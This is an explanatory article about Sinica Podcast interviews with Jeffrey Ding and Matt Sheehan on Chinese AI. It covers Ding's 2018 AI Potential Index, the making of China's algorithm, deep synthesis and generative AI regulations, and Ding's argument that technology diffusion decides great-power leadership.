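# The Sinica Podcast on Chinese AI: Matt Sheehan and Jeffrey Ding

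## The podcast, the two guests and the first episodes, 2018 to 2019

The Sinica Podcast is a weekly English-language programme about current affairs in China. Kaiser Kuo and Jeremy Goldkorn founded it in Beijing in 2010, and Kuo still hosts it. During his twenty-odd years in China, Kuo worked in rock music and technology journalism and, according to ChinaFile, was director of international communications at Baidu, the search company that became one of the country's main developers of AI. Most episodes are long interviews about a book or a piece of research. The UW-Madison Center for East Asian Studies reported in *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024) that the programme averaged a million listeners a year over six years.

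The US-based news company SupChina, later renamed The China Project, published the show from May 2016. The company ran out of money in November 2023, as Wang, Han and Patrick reported in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*. After three months off the air, Kuo brought Sinica back as an independent programme with sponsorship from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and announced its return in *And I'm back! Miss me?*. The audio is free, and paying subscribers also get full transcripts and Kuo's essays.

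Jeffrey Ding and Matt Sheehan both came to Chinese AI by reading and reporting in Chinese. Ding was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa City. He went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and worked there at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group within the Future of Humanity Institute. He writes ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese articles about AI into English. A McKinsey podcast compared the problem it addresses to a one-way mirror, because Chinese readers follow Western work on AI but little of what Chinese writers publish, even openly, reaches Western readers. Ding now teaches political science at George Washington University and has written a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

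Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the first China correspondent of the WorldPost, a sister publication of the Huffington Post. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, where he studied, among other subjects, how top AI researchers move between countries. He is now a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His page *About Matt* lists an investigation of China's AI regulations first among his favourite works.

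Sinica has carried four episodes with one or the other of them.

| Date | Host | Length | Guest and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Jordan Schneider | not listed | Ding on China's AI ambitions |
| August 2019 | Kuo and Goldkorn | at least 42 minutes | Sheehan on California and China |
| 27 March 2025 | Kuo | 46 minutes | Ding on how technology spreads |
| 1 May 2026 | Kat Duffy, moderator | 66 minutes | Ding and three other panellists on technology and rivalry |

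Schneider, not Kuo, conducted the first of these interviews. His show, ChinaEconTalk, was joining Sinica's network that week, and the Sinica Podcast ran his conversation with Ding as a crossover. Sinica's page for it is undated, but the podcast directory Podm8 lists the same conversation in Schneider's own feed under 3 October 2018. Because Kuo had not conducted that interview, he welcomes Ding to Sinica "at long last" in the 2025 interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* The 2026 episode is the audio of a panel from a conference at Johns Hopkins University on 3 April, as Kuo explains in the *Sinica Podcast* episode notes. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, moderated the panel.

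The two later episodes use some technical terms. A general purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, keeps improving and finds uses across most of the economy. Scholars often shorten the phrase to "GPT", which can be confused with OpenAI's models. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the firms that develop it to ordinary users across the economy. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Chinese companies often release such models, and the practice is now a matter of state policy. In 2026 Trivium China, another show in the Sinica network, discussed reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how Chinese firms release their weights.

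### What Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018

In 2018 the debate was over a more basic question, whether China had already caught up. Sinica introduced an episode from the start of that year, *Inside China's AI revolution, with Jessi Hempel*, by saying that recognition of China's progress had turned into "shock and awe". Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who ran the venture fund Sinovation Ventures, made the best-known case that China had caught up. Kuo and Goldkorn interviewed him that October, when he had just published *AI Superpowers*, according to the date on The China Project's *Kai-Fu Lee on potential 'Sputnik moments' in AI* (2018).

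Lee argued from the history of science that breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning are rare and that another might not come for several decades. If so, the remaining work was to apply known methods in fields such as banking, driving and medicine. Lee called this the "age of implementation". On the Sinica episode *Kai-Fu Lee and the U.S.-China AI rivalry*, he said that China excelled at implementation, had arguably caught up with the United States, and might lead over the next five years.

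Lee had several reasons for thinking that implementation favoured China. According to an IEEE ComSoc summary of one of his keynotes, he compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil and credited a brutal home market with producing tough entrepreneurs. He also cited research by the firm CB Insights showing that Chinese companies drew 48 per cent of the world's AI investment in 2017, against 38 per cent for American ones. He told Sinica's hosts that the Chinese state's spending on infrastructure resembled Eisenhower's construction of the interstate highways.

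This was a narrower claim than "China is winning". Lee conceded to WBUR (2018) that the United States led in research, and on Sinica he expected American companies to stay far ahead in the developed countries, with China a major force in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. He also had a financial interest in China's success, since his fund invested in Chinese start-ups. The weak point in his argument was its opening premise, that research had become less important and so the American lead in it mattered little. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is debatable whether large language models were a new breakthrough or an extension of an old one, but they came out of research labs, first in the United States, and they changed what companies could implement.

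### "Deciphering China's AI Dream"

Ding had already tested the belief in Chinese parity with rough numbers. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* appeared in March 2018, seven months before Lee's interview, and addresses an earlier version of Lee's argument made by Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer. Lu had argued that data was the "primary means of production" in AI and would outweigh China's weaknesses in other areas.

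Much of the paper concerns the AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding pointed out that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, that large companies were already moving into AI, and that ministries were competing for control of the policy. Foreign readers tended to see the plan as an order from the top that had started all this activity. The plan did not mention the science ministry's rivals, but within months one of them had issued its own action plan, and the number of offices helping to carry out the national plan had grown to fifteen.

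Ding also disputed the idea that nobody in China discussed AI safety or ethics. His evidence here was thinner, enough to refute that claim but not to show much more. Researchers at Tencent had published a book calling for "strong regulations", and lawyers and officials had debated the subject at a seminar. But he counted only one person from a Chinese institution among more than 150 attendees at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI.

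To compare the two countries' capabilities, Ding split AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, he looked for measures he could count and calculated each country's share of the world total. He averaged the measures when a driver had several, then averaged the four drivers to get what he called the AI Potential Index. A country that controlled all of the world's AI would score 100.

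| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | number of AI companies; investment 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
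| **Index** | average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. The calculation included Lee's 48 per cent as one of three measures of the commercial sector. Even if that measure alone had represented the whole sector, China would still have trailed, with a score of roughly 23 to 32.

The useful thing about an index like this is that one can ask what would have to be true for the other side to be right. Suppose Qi Lu was correct and data deserves more weight. Ding multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other three by *x*, and looked for the value at which the countries tie. The other three scores add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the condition is

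20*x* + 48.5/*x* = 5.5*x* + 124.6/*x*

which gives an *x* of about 2.29. Data then counts *x*² times as much as any other driver, or a little over five times (Ding's text has the looser "over four times"). Someone who believed in parity in 2018 on the strength of China's data had to believe something of that size. Alternatively, with the weights left equal and the American score unchanged, China would have needed about 82 per cent of the world's data.

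The hardware ranking looks solid. American firms had half of world semiconductor production and Chinese firms 4 per cent, and none of the ten largest Chinese chip companies specialised in the graphics processors that train AI systems. The investment figures are much less reliable. One source put Chinese companies' share of global AI investment at 6.6 per cent over five years, and another put it at 33 per cent over an unclear period. The drivers were weighted equally for convenience, since a survey of AI experts had found no agreement on which mattered most. Counting phone users doesn't measure how good the data are or what they are useful for.

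Ding came to regard that last problem as serious. In Wiblin and Harris's *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020), he recalled that his colleagues had debated whether to publish the index at all, and called it a "very rough first shot approximation". He said a country's number of mobile users has no meaningful bearing on who gets a head start in self-driving cars. He now preferred to ask which country led in each part of the business, from basic software to finished products. The scores of 17 and 33 describe 2015 to 2017. They were good evidence against the claim that China had already overtaken the United States, but they could not have shown who would build the best systems later.

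The measures in the table also leave out the hospitals, factories and offices that use AI, because each one counts a resource or an output of the AI industry itself. Ding was already turning to this wider use of AI in August 2019, when he told the Future of Life Institute, on *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), that the contest was over "who can absorb AI advances from abroad better" and spread them through the economy. He later developed this point into a theory in his book.

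In the crossover episode, Ding and Schneider discussed the paper, the links between Chinese technology companies and government targets, military uses of AI, and the ethics of AI in what the episode notes call China's "police state".

### Sheehan on broken ties

In the same month, August 2019, Sheehan appeared on Sinica to discuss his book, *The Transpacific Experiment*, a study of the dealings between China and California. He described how the contact needed to absorb advances from abroad was being cut. The China Project's *Matt Sheehan on 'Chinafornia'* lists the subjects: Silicon Valley's weakening ties with Chinese technology firms, the arrival in America of the Dalian Wanda conglomerate, and the future of relations between the two countries.

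The Chinese and American AI industries had many ties, and Ding's paper includes some of the figures. Baidu had two research labs in Silicon Valley, and Tencent had one in Seattle. Baidu had also hired Andrew Ng, a former head of the research team Google Brain, who stayed for three years, and Qi Lu, a former executive vice president of Microsoft. From 2016 to 2017, Chinese-backed investments in American AI start-ups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed investments in Chinese ones rose from 5 to 20. But in September 2017 the White House blocked a Chinese state-backed fund from buying an American chip company, and American officials were examining such deals more closely.

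Sheehan thought the trade war had made this general. The two governments might have balanced a lopsided relationship through more integration. Instead, he said, they were "tearing apart many of those links at the ground level" by stopping people from working together, closing off money in both directions, and trying to close off ideas as well. He offered this as his own view, as a reporter, of a process still under way. The index counts a lab as Chinese capability even if it trains its models on American processors and its director learned the trade at Microsoft. A table of national shares therefore doesn't show that part of this capability depends on continued exchange between the two countries.

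Students were a different kind of link, which Sheehan traces to American university budgets. The financial crisis and years of falling public funding had left universities short of money, and they could not expect the state to make up the difference. They looked for other sources, and "the most promising source right there, was China." This required no plan from Washington or Beijing. Universities were covering their own shortfall, which also meant that either government could bring it back with a decision made for national security reasons.

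The interview came before the work on regulation for which Sheehan is now best known. When Kuo covered China's draft rules on generative AI in a 2023 episode, his guests were Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum. Sinica asks each guest to recommend something at the end, usually a book or a film, and *Matt Sheehan on California's role in U.S.-China relations* records that Sheehan used his turn to ask for more people to study the AI relationship between the United States and China.

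## How China came to regulate AI, 2021 to 2023

Sheehan became one of those people. He later told Grace Shao he had bet that if China stayed at or near the frontier of AI, its domestic rules would affect safety and growth far beyond its borders. The rules were new when he began. Between 2021 and 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of three binding regulations, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

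Sheehan explained how China's AI rules came about in two papers for Carnegie, *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024). He has discussed the research on podcasts other than Sinica, including ChinaTalk and CSIS's *Mapping Chinese AI Regulation with Matt Sheehan*.

### Three rules in two years

The rule on recommendation algorithms goes back to the Party's quarrel with a news app. In 2012 ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao, an app that used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not try to teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied that month that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In April 2018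 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan accepts that the app had real problems with vulgar content and shady medical advertisements, but he thinks the main issue was control. The Party could hold a person responsible when a newspaper or website gave a story prominence, but Toutiao had left that decision to software.

The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) apply to companies in mainland China that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch work. These companies must favour "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches. They must also let users switch recommendations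 off, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

The rule also created the algorithm registry, a CAC database. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. The regulator then has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Such services also need a security assessment. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, can also mean safety. Sheehan, talking to Shao, credited Ding with discussing this ambiguity very early on.

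The public sees only a short version of each filing. Sheehan worked out from the CAC's user manual that companies must also list their training datasets and disclose whether the input data includes biometric features. Companies register each algorithm separately, so some had to make more than five filings for one app.

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio or video by algorithm. China regulated it in response to deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images and recordings of people. The CAC and two ministries signed the rule on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. The text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) binds the services that offer such tools, the firms that supply their technology and, on some points, the users. Services must verify users' real identities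 and review both inputs and outputs. They must attach an unobtrusive mark to everything they generate, and a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public. Nobody may remove the labels. Tools that edit faces or voices need a security assessment, and their providers must prompt users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit. The technology's suppliers must file in the registry too.

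OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing. The deep synthesis rule already formally covered chatbots, but its drafters had faked faces in mind, and it contained little on training data. The CAC therefore issued a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces, and it took effect on 15 August. It binds anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public, including through a programming interface. It refers providers to the deep synthesis rule for labelling and to the recommendation rule for filing. Its additions mostly concern training data.

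### How a concern becomes a rule

On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in 2025, Sheehan said the biggest American misconception about Chinese AI was that Xi Jinping personally dictates policy on it. Sheehan's alternative is a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as a new technology, a new business model or a scandal. The views of Xi and the Party then determine whether the change counts as a problem and which responses are unacceptable. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists, AI scientists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. Ministries and Party bodies then write the rule and compete over what goes into it. Proposals often move up the funnel as well as down.

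Much of the drafting happens in private, but Sheehan pieced together the usual steps. A bureau of the CAC consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one rule, and may ask a few of them to write parts of the text. The draft circulates among the CAC's other bureaus, then among other ministries, before the CAC publishes it for comment. The ministries see the revised version once more, and some of them sign it. The final text can reflect what a ministry required in return for signing. Between the draft and final versions of the recommendation rule, for example, the market regulator became a co-signatory and a clause against monopolistic behaviour appeared.

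Sheehan argues that Xi stayed out of the details of the rules. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so here, and the texts lack the uncompromising approach that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions. On its own, this would prove little, because the government is secretive. The better evidence is that many provisions can be traced to sources other than Xi. In Sheehan's account, Xi still sets the general direction and can stop anything he dislikes.

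The funnel is better at explaining where a finished clause came from than at predicting when the next one will arrive. In July 2023 Sheehan wrote that China would probably pass a national AI law and that a draft could appear later that year or in 2024. By February 2024 he was describing China as still debating whether to have one.

### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

All four layers shaped the deep synthesis rule, though unequally. Deepfakes reached the wider Chinese public in February 2019, when an internet user called Face Change Bro replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi, in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread immediately, and within two days its maker had withdrawn it and apologised. That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release.

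Sheehan found no long period of ideological analysis of deepfakes like the one Toutiao had provoked, because officials could easily see the danger of fabricated video. The Party's leadership did take a position in December 2020, when the Central Committee put deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on a long list of legal matters to address by 2025. But the CAC had been working on both since at least 2019, and Sheehan counts their place on the list as a success for the agency, which had lobbied for it.

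The debate over what to do drew heavily on foreign work. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and one cited a video explainer from Carnegie. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under the industry ministry, to set up a technical committee. The committee collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes and began drafting ways to evaluate the detectors.

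Tencent had a commercial interest in this debate. Besides the messaging app WeChat, it owned streaming platforms, a film studio and successful games, all of which could use generated media. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all AI-generated content "deepfakes". The institute proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but asked governments not to rush.

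The bureaucracy had already produced two stopgaps. In April 2019 a subcommittee of the legislature announced a civil code amendment against using technology to fabricate someone's likeness, and that November the CAC and two other agencies required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. When the CAC published its fuller draft in January 2022, the title used Tencent's term, and the word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article.

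The evidence that the term came from Tencent is good, because Sheehan found no use of it in state media before the report. He could not establish how it got into the draft. Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or the drafters may have picked up a word already in use. He expressed fewer reservations when he told the story to the Center for Humane Technology, saying that the term went directly from the company into the regulation.

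Tencent may not have come out ahead. To show how useful the technology was, its researchers had described many kinds of generated media, and the regulators adopted that broad definition along with Tencent's term. A rule that began with face-swapping came to cover image enhancement and machine-written text. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have intended to make the rule that broad anyway.

### The draft that Sinica discussed

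Kuo's May 2023 episode on the generative AI draft featured Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, and Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who had translated the draft. According to The China Project's transcript, Daum saw hardly any difference between "deep synthesis" as the earlier rule defined it and "generative AI" as the draft did, and he was surprised that the CAC was updating a rule only months after it took effect.

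Schaefer thought the problem was the draft's requirements for training data. Article 7 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data. She said OpenAI had basically trained its model on the internet, which is full of inaccurate and partial material, so a Chinese company could not legally do the same. No law defined what counted as accurate or objective. Daum gave the example of an old picture of a unicorn. The content is false because unicorns don't exist, but the file may be a perfectly accurate reproduction of the picture.

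Daum also found the copyright clause circular. It prohibited training data that infringed copyright, but it was legally unsettled whether using a work as training data infringes copyright. He was unsure what the personal information clause would cover, for instance whether it would apply to a stranger in the background of a street photograph.

Kuo asked whether Chinese companies could train on imperfect data and then correct the model through human feedback, as OpenAI had done. Schaefer said that depended on whether regulators would let them make mistakes in public. Under the draft as it stood, she expected narrow business tools in the short to medium term. A carmaker, for instance, could train a model on its own customer data and show regulators exactly what it was for. Kuo compared building a giant neural network for such a job to killing a fly with a shotgun. Daum was less pessimistic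 about the spread of AI-generated content. In his view, people wanted it, and China's speech rules are mostly used against content that causes a disturbance, though the threat of punishment also discourages harmless speech.

Neither guest treated the draft as final. Daum said regulators liked to act early on a problem and were willing to back down later. Schaefer compared them to start-ups that "fail fast and often", because a one-party state can issue an unfinished rule and revise it without a legislative fight. She predicted that companies would tell the CAC the draft would put them out of business, and that readers could infer their complaints by comparing the draft with the final version.

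### What changed by July

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | research, development and use of products; services to the public | services to the public; research and in-house use exempt |
| Training data | ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Output | must be true and accurate | take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
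| Copyright in training | data may not contain infringing content | providers may not infringe others' lawful rights |
| Filing and security assessment | before serving the public | for services that can affect opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | filter it, and retrain within three months | stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Users' identity | real names required | no such clause |
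| Profiling of users | prohibited | no such clause; no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Over-reliance and addiction | protect all users | protect minors |
| Fines under the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | none, though regulators may suspend a service |

Schaefer's prediction about the text was right. The clause that had worried her most, on the accuracy of training data, now required an effort rather than a guarantee. The requirement that output be true and accurate, which Sheehan had called an unsolved technical problem for language models, changed in the same way. The wording of the copyright clause changed too, but it still leaves open whether training counts as infringement. The requirement to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information stayed almost the same.

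Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. The final text dropped the real-name clause, but the deep synthesis rule, which covers chatbots, has the same requirement. The exemption for research may only clarify the draft, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text is stricter in places. It adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities and has a longer list of prohibited content, which includes harm to the nation's image.

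PwC (2023) attributed the changes to feedback from stakeholders, which fits Schaefer's forecast. Sheehan also points to technological and economic shifts that changed how the government weighed political security against AI development. Either explanation would account for the softer text, so it is hard to say who brought the changes about.

Schaefer's forecast that the industry would be confined to narrow tools was based on clauses in the draft, and it no longer applied once those clauses were dropped. Chinese companies went on to build general models, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's came close to the best American ones. The rules cannot have stifled the industry, but this doesn't show how much time and money companies spent on compliance.

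### Whether the rules are only censorship

There is a good case for calling these rules censorship. Sheehan ranks information control as their first and overriding goal. Whether a company must file depends on its power to affect public opinion, which is a political criterion. Zou and Zhang also find that the generative AI measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

Events after July 2023 strengthen the case. Regulators began to treat registration almost as a licence, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Companies now only had to try to be accurate, but in October a standards body proposed specific tests for sensitive content. As Sheehan describes them, objectionable material had to stay below 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as politics, ideology, race and gender, had to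 be acceptable.

But censorship doesn't explain Article 20 of the recommendation rule, which protects workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, drawing on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, reported that the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights, and that some of them died. The article caused a public outcry, which advisers on the rule told Sheehan led to the clause. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him in 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan's registry filing describes a system that makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest.

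This is evidence that the rule changed what companies did, or at least what they reported doing. Sheehan did not measure whether couriers were better off, and what he heard suggested their work was still gruelling. The police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes.

Sheehan also replies that the registry is reusable, because once it exists, a ministry can add a filing requirement to a new rule without designing a system from scratch. Both later rules included such a requirement. Other governments could use a similar registry for different purposes. During the drafting, one expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

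Sheehan has less evidence that regulators became more skilled. At an early meeting with ByteDance, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors. Sheehan regards such meetings as awkward but probably necessary. The tests proposed in 2023 suggest that officials, or the experts around them, had by then learned something, mainly about checking content. The CAC was also willing to enforce its rules. In April 2022 it announced a campaign to put the recommendation rule into effect (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, 2022).

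On Sinica, Schaefer described Chinese internet policy as a bit of sweet and a bit of sour, with more state control over information but also real protection for consumers. Regulators dropped the draft ban on profiling chatbot users from the final text and, as Toner and colleagues record, also dropped an explicit ban on discriminatory user tags from the recommendation rule. The remaining protections shield people from companies much more than from the state. China's registry covers private firms and gives officials far more information about them than it gives the public, whereas New York's directory lets residents check on their own government.

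## Ding's case that adoption matters more than invention, March 2025

Sinica released Kuo's interview with Ding on 27 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's success. The interview focused more on who puts the best models to use than on who builds them. A few weeks earlier, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss had named Ding in "Paying It Forward", the segment in which guests recommend someone else worth following, and Ding in turn named Sheehan.

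Kuo wanted to spend less time on Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, than on what had happened since it came out. After Ding summarised the argument, they discussed China's "diffusion deficit", the effects of institutions and culture, and technologies that China had spread successfully. They then talked about open source, an article by He Pengyu on semiconductors, and the changes Ding might make to his China chapter in a second edition. According to Kuo's notes, he asked whether China's powerful technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit.

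Ding said that leadership in an industrial revolution is "less about who can create the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" and more about how well a country connects its Silicon Valleys to places like his home town, Iowa City. In each revolution he studied, several advanced economies competed over the breakthroughs, and one then spread the new technology further than the rest.

### Two theories of technological leadership

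The book addresses a narrower question than its title suggests. In another interview that spring, ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), Ding said he wanted to know how technology raises one country above its rivals in cases where technology is the cause. He was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He measures the result by productivity because it sustains long-term growth and because, as the historian Paul Kennedy showed, countries tend to gain economic leadership first and turn it into military and political influence later.

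According to a 2024 IMF review of the book, Kennedy also helped popularise the "leading-sector" theory, which Ding rejects. In this theory, a country rises by dominating a new and fast-growing industry, as Britain did with cotton textiles. Ding contrasts it with his own theory on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | almost immediately | after decades |
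| The stage that decides who leads | invention and first sale | spread through the economy |
| Where productivity grows | one or two industries | most industries |
| What training should provide | a few brilliant experts | many competent engineers |

The slowness in the first row comes from the work each industry has to do for itself. Ding's example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity ran their machines in groups. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own electric drive and rearranged the factory around that. In the United States, about four decades passed between the electric dynamo and an economy-wide rise in productivity.

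This adapting takes people who understand the technology well enough to fit it to a new job, and no country can staff thousands of workplaces with star inventors. This is the reason for the last row of the table. Courses that teach a standard body of engineering knowledge produce people who can apply the same methods in many industries.

Fredrik Erixon, who conducted the ECIPE interview, asked whether technology spreads faster now. Ding answered that it does, a little, but that computers still took decades to show up in productivity figures. He also cited a 2015 study in which Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that innovations now reach the leading firms of different countries sooner, while the gap within each country between those firms and the rest has grown. If that is right, globalisation has made foreign inventions easier to obtain and left domestic adoption as the harder part.

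Ding dates the current wave of AI from 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet showed what deep learning could do. He expects no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first. If AI took as long as electricity did to have that effect, it would come in about 2052, so his forecast allows for AI to spread much faster than electricity did.

### Three industrial revolutions

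Ding compares the two theories in three historical cases, which he also sets out in the article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*. The first, Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, separates them least, because both theories predict that Britain would lead. In the leading-sector account, Britain rose because of cotton and inventors such as James Watt. Ding credits iron machinery, which spread through many industries because Britain had more engineers with a working knowledge of mechanics. Many of them had learned it at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes rather than at universities. Ding replies to historians who attribute Britain's lead to coal that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery came into wide use, but used the machines less.

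In the second case, from 1870 to 1913, the theories point to different countries. Chemicals were the most science-based industry of the period, and Germany dominated it, above all in synthetic dyes. The best American chemistry students were going to Germany for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and Germany never did. Ding attributes this to American schools such as MIT, which turned techniques common to many chemical processes, such as crystallisation, into a discipline called chemical engineering. Dye makers, oil companies and food preservers could all use it. Machine tools had a similar effect in manufacturing.

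Japan is the best test of the leading-sector theory, which wrongly predicts that Japanese firms' dominance of consumer electronics in the 1980s would lead to economic leadership for Japan. Computers instead spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding again points to training, this time to American degrees in computer science.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated these findings with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was so much smaller. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its whole economy about 71 per cent. This answers the point about population but does not address Kang's other explanation,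 that Japan was unwilling to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. That explanation is hard to separate from Ding's, since a country that resists reform in general may also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers.

Ding has only three cases, so he adds a statistical chapter that relates training in software engineering to computer use across a larger group of countries. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general purpose. Ding concedes that such forecasts are imperfect but cites a method that counts the patent fields in which a technology is mentioned.

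Wei and Solingen make a similar but more damaging objection about training. They ask how to tell a good training system from a bad one before seeing its results, and Ding admits that he doesn't specify this. He says the form of training has changed from night lectures to university degrees while its function has stayed the same. That is reasonable as history, but anyone applying the theory to AI has to guess which institutions to count. Ding told ECIPE that company certificates and open-source communities might come to matter alongside universities.

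### The diffusion deficit

A country has a diffusion deficit when it is good at producing new technology and much worse at putting it to use. Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength led foreign observers to overrate its prospects after the Second World War. He measured China's deficit in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). He had already presented the results to a US congressional commission in February 2023, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023).

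Ding took his data from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of these indicators into two groups. Innovation capacity includes the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its three biggest corporate investors. Diffusion capacity includes the strength of the links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

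| Average world ranking, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Difference | 33.4 | 15.0 |

The two countries are about two places apart on innovation and about twenty apart on diffusion. China ranks 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, but this drop is less dramatic than it looks because the United States also ranks lower on diffusion. China's drop is about 18 places larger than the American one.

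The groups also differ in that measures of diffusion tend to be averages over a whole economy, which counts against China. Ding mentions two such averages in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview: the share of businesses that use information technology and households' access to computers. A very large country can have three superb universities and three rich companies while most of its people are poor. Part of the deficit may therefore only reflect that China in 2020 was a huge middle-income country. Ding could fairly reply that the average is what matters for productivity. But the cause affects the forecast, because a gap that comes from low income should narrow as China grows richer, while one that comes from poor training may not.

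His other evidence partly shares this problem. China ranked 83rd in a 2017 United Nations index of access to computing and communications, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and industrial software, which are closer to the uses of AI that Ding has in mind.

For AI, he counted universities that employ at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. (In the June 2023 interview he put the figures at about 400 and 100, apparently from memory.) Ding uses the count to show where a country can train average AI engineers, who can adapt an existing model to a particular task. It is an odd measure for that purpose, because a college could teach these practical skills well without publishing research. The count also gives equal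 weight to a university with a hundred AI students and one with ten thousand. Ding did not count graduates because China's large totals conceal big differences in quality.

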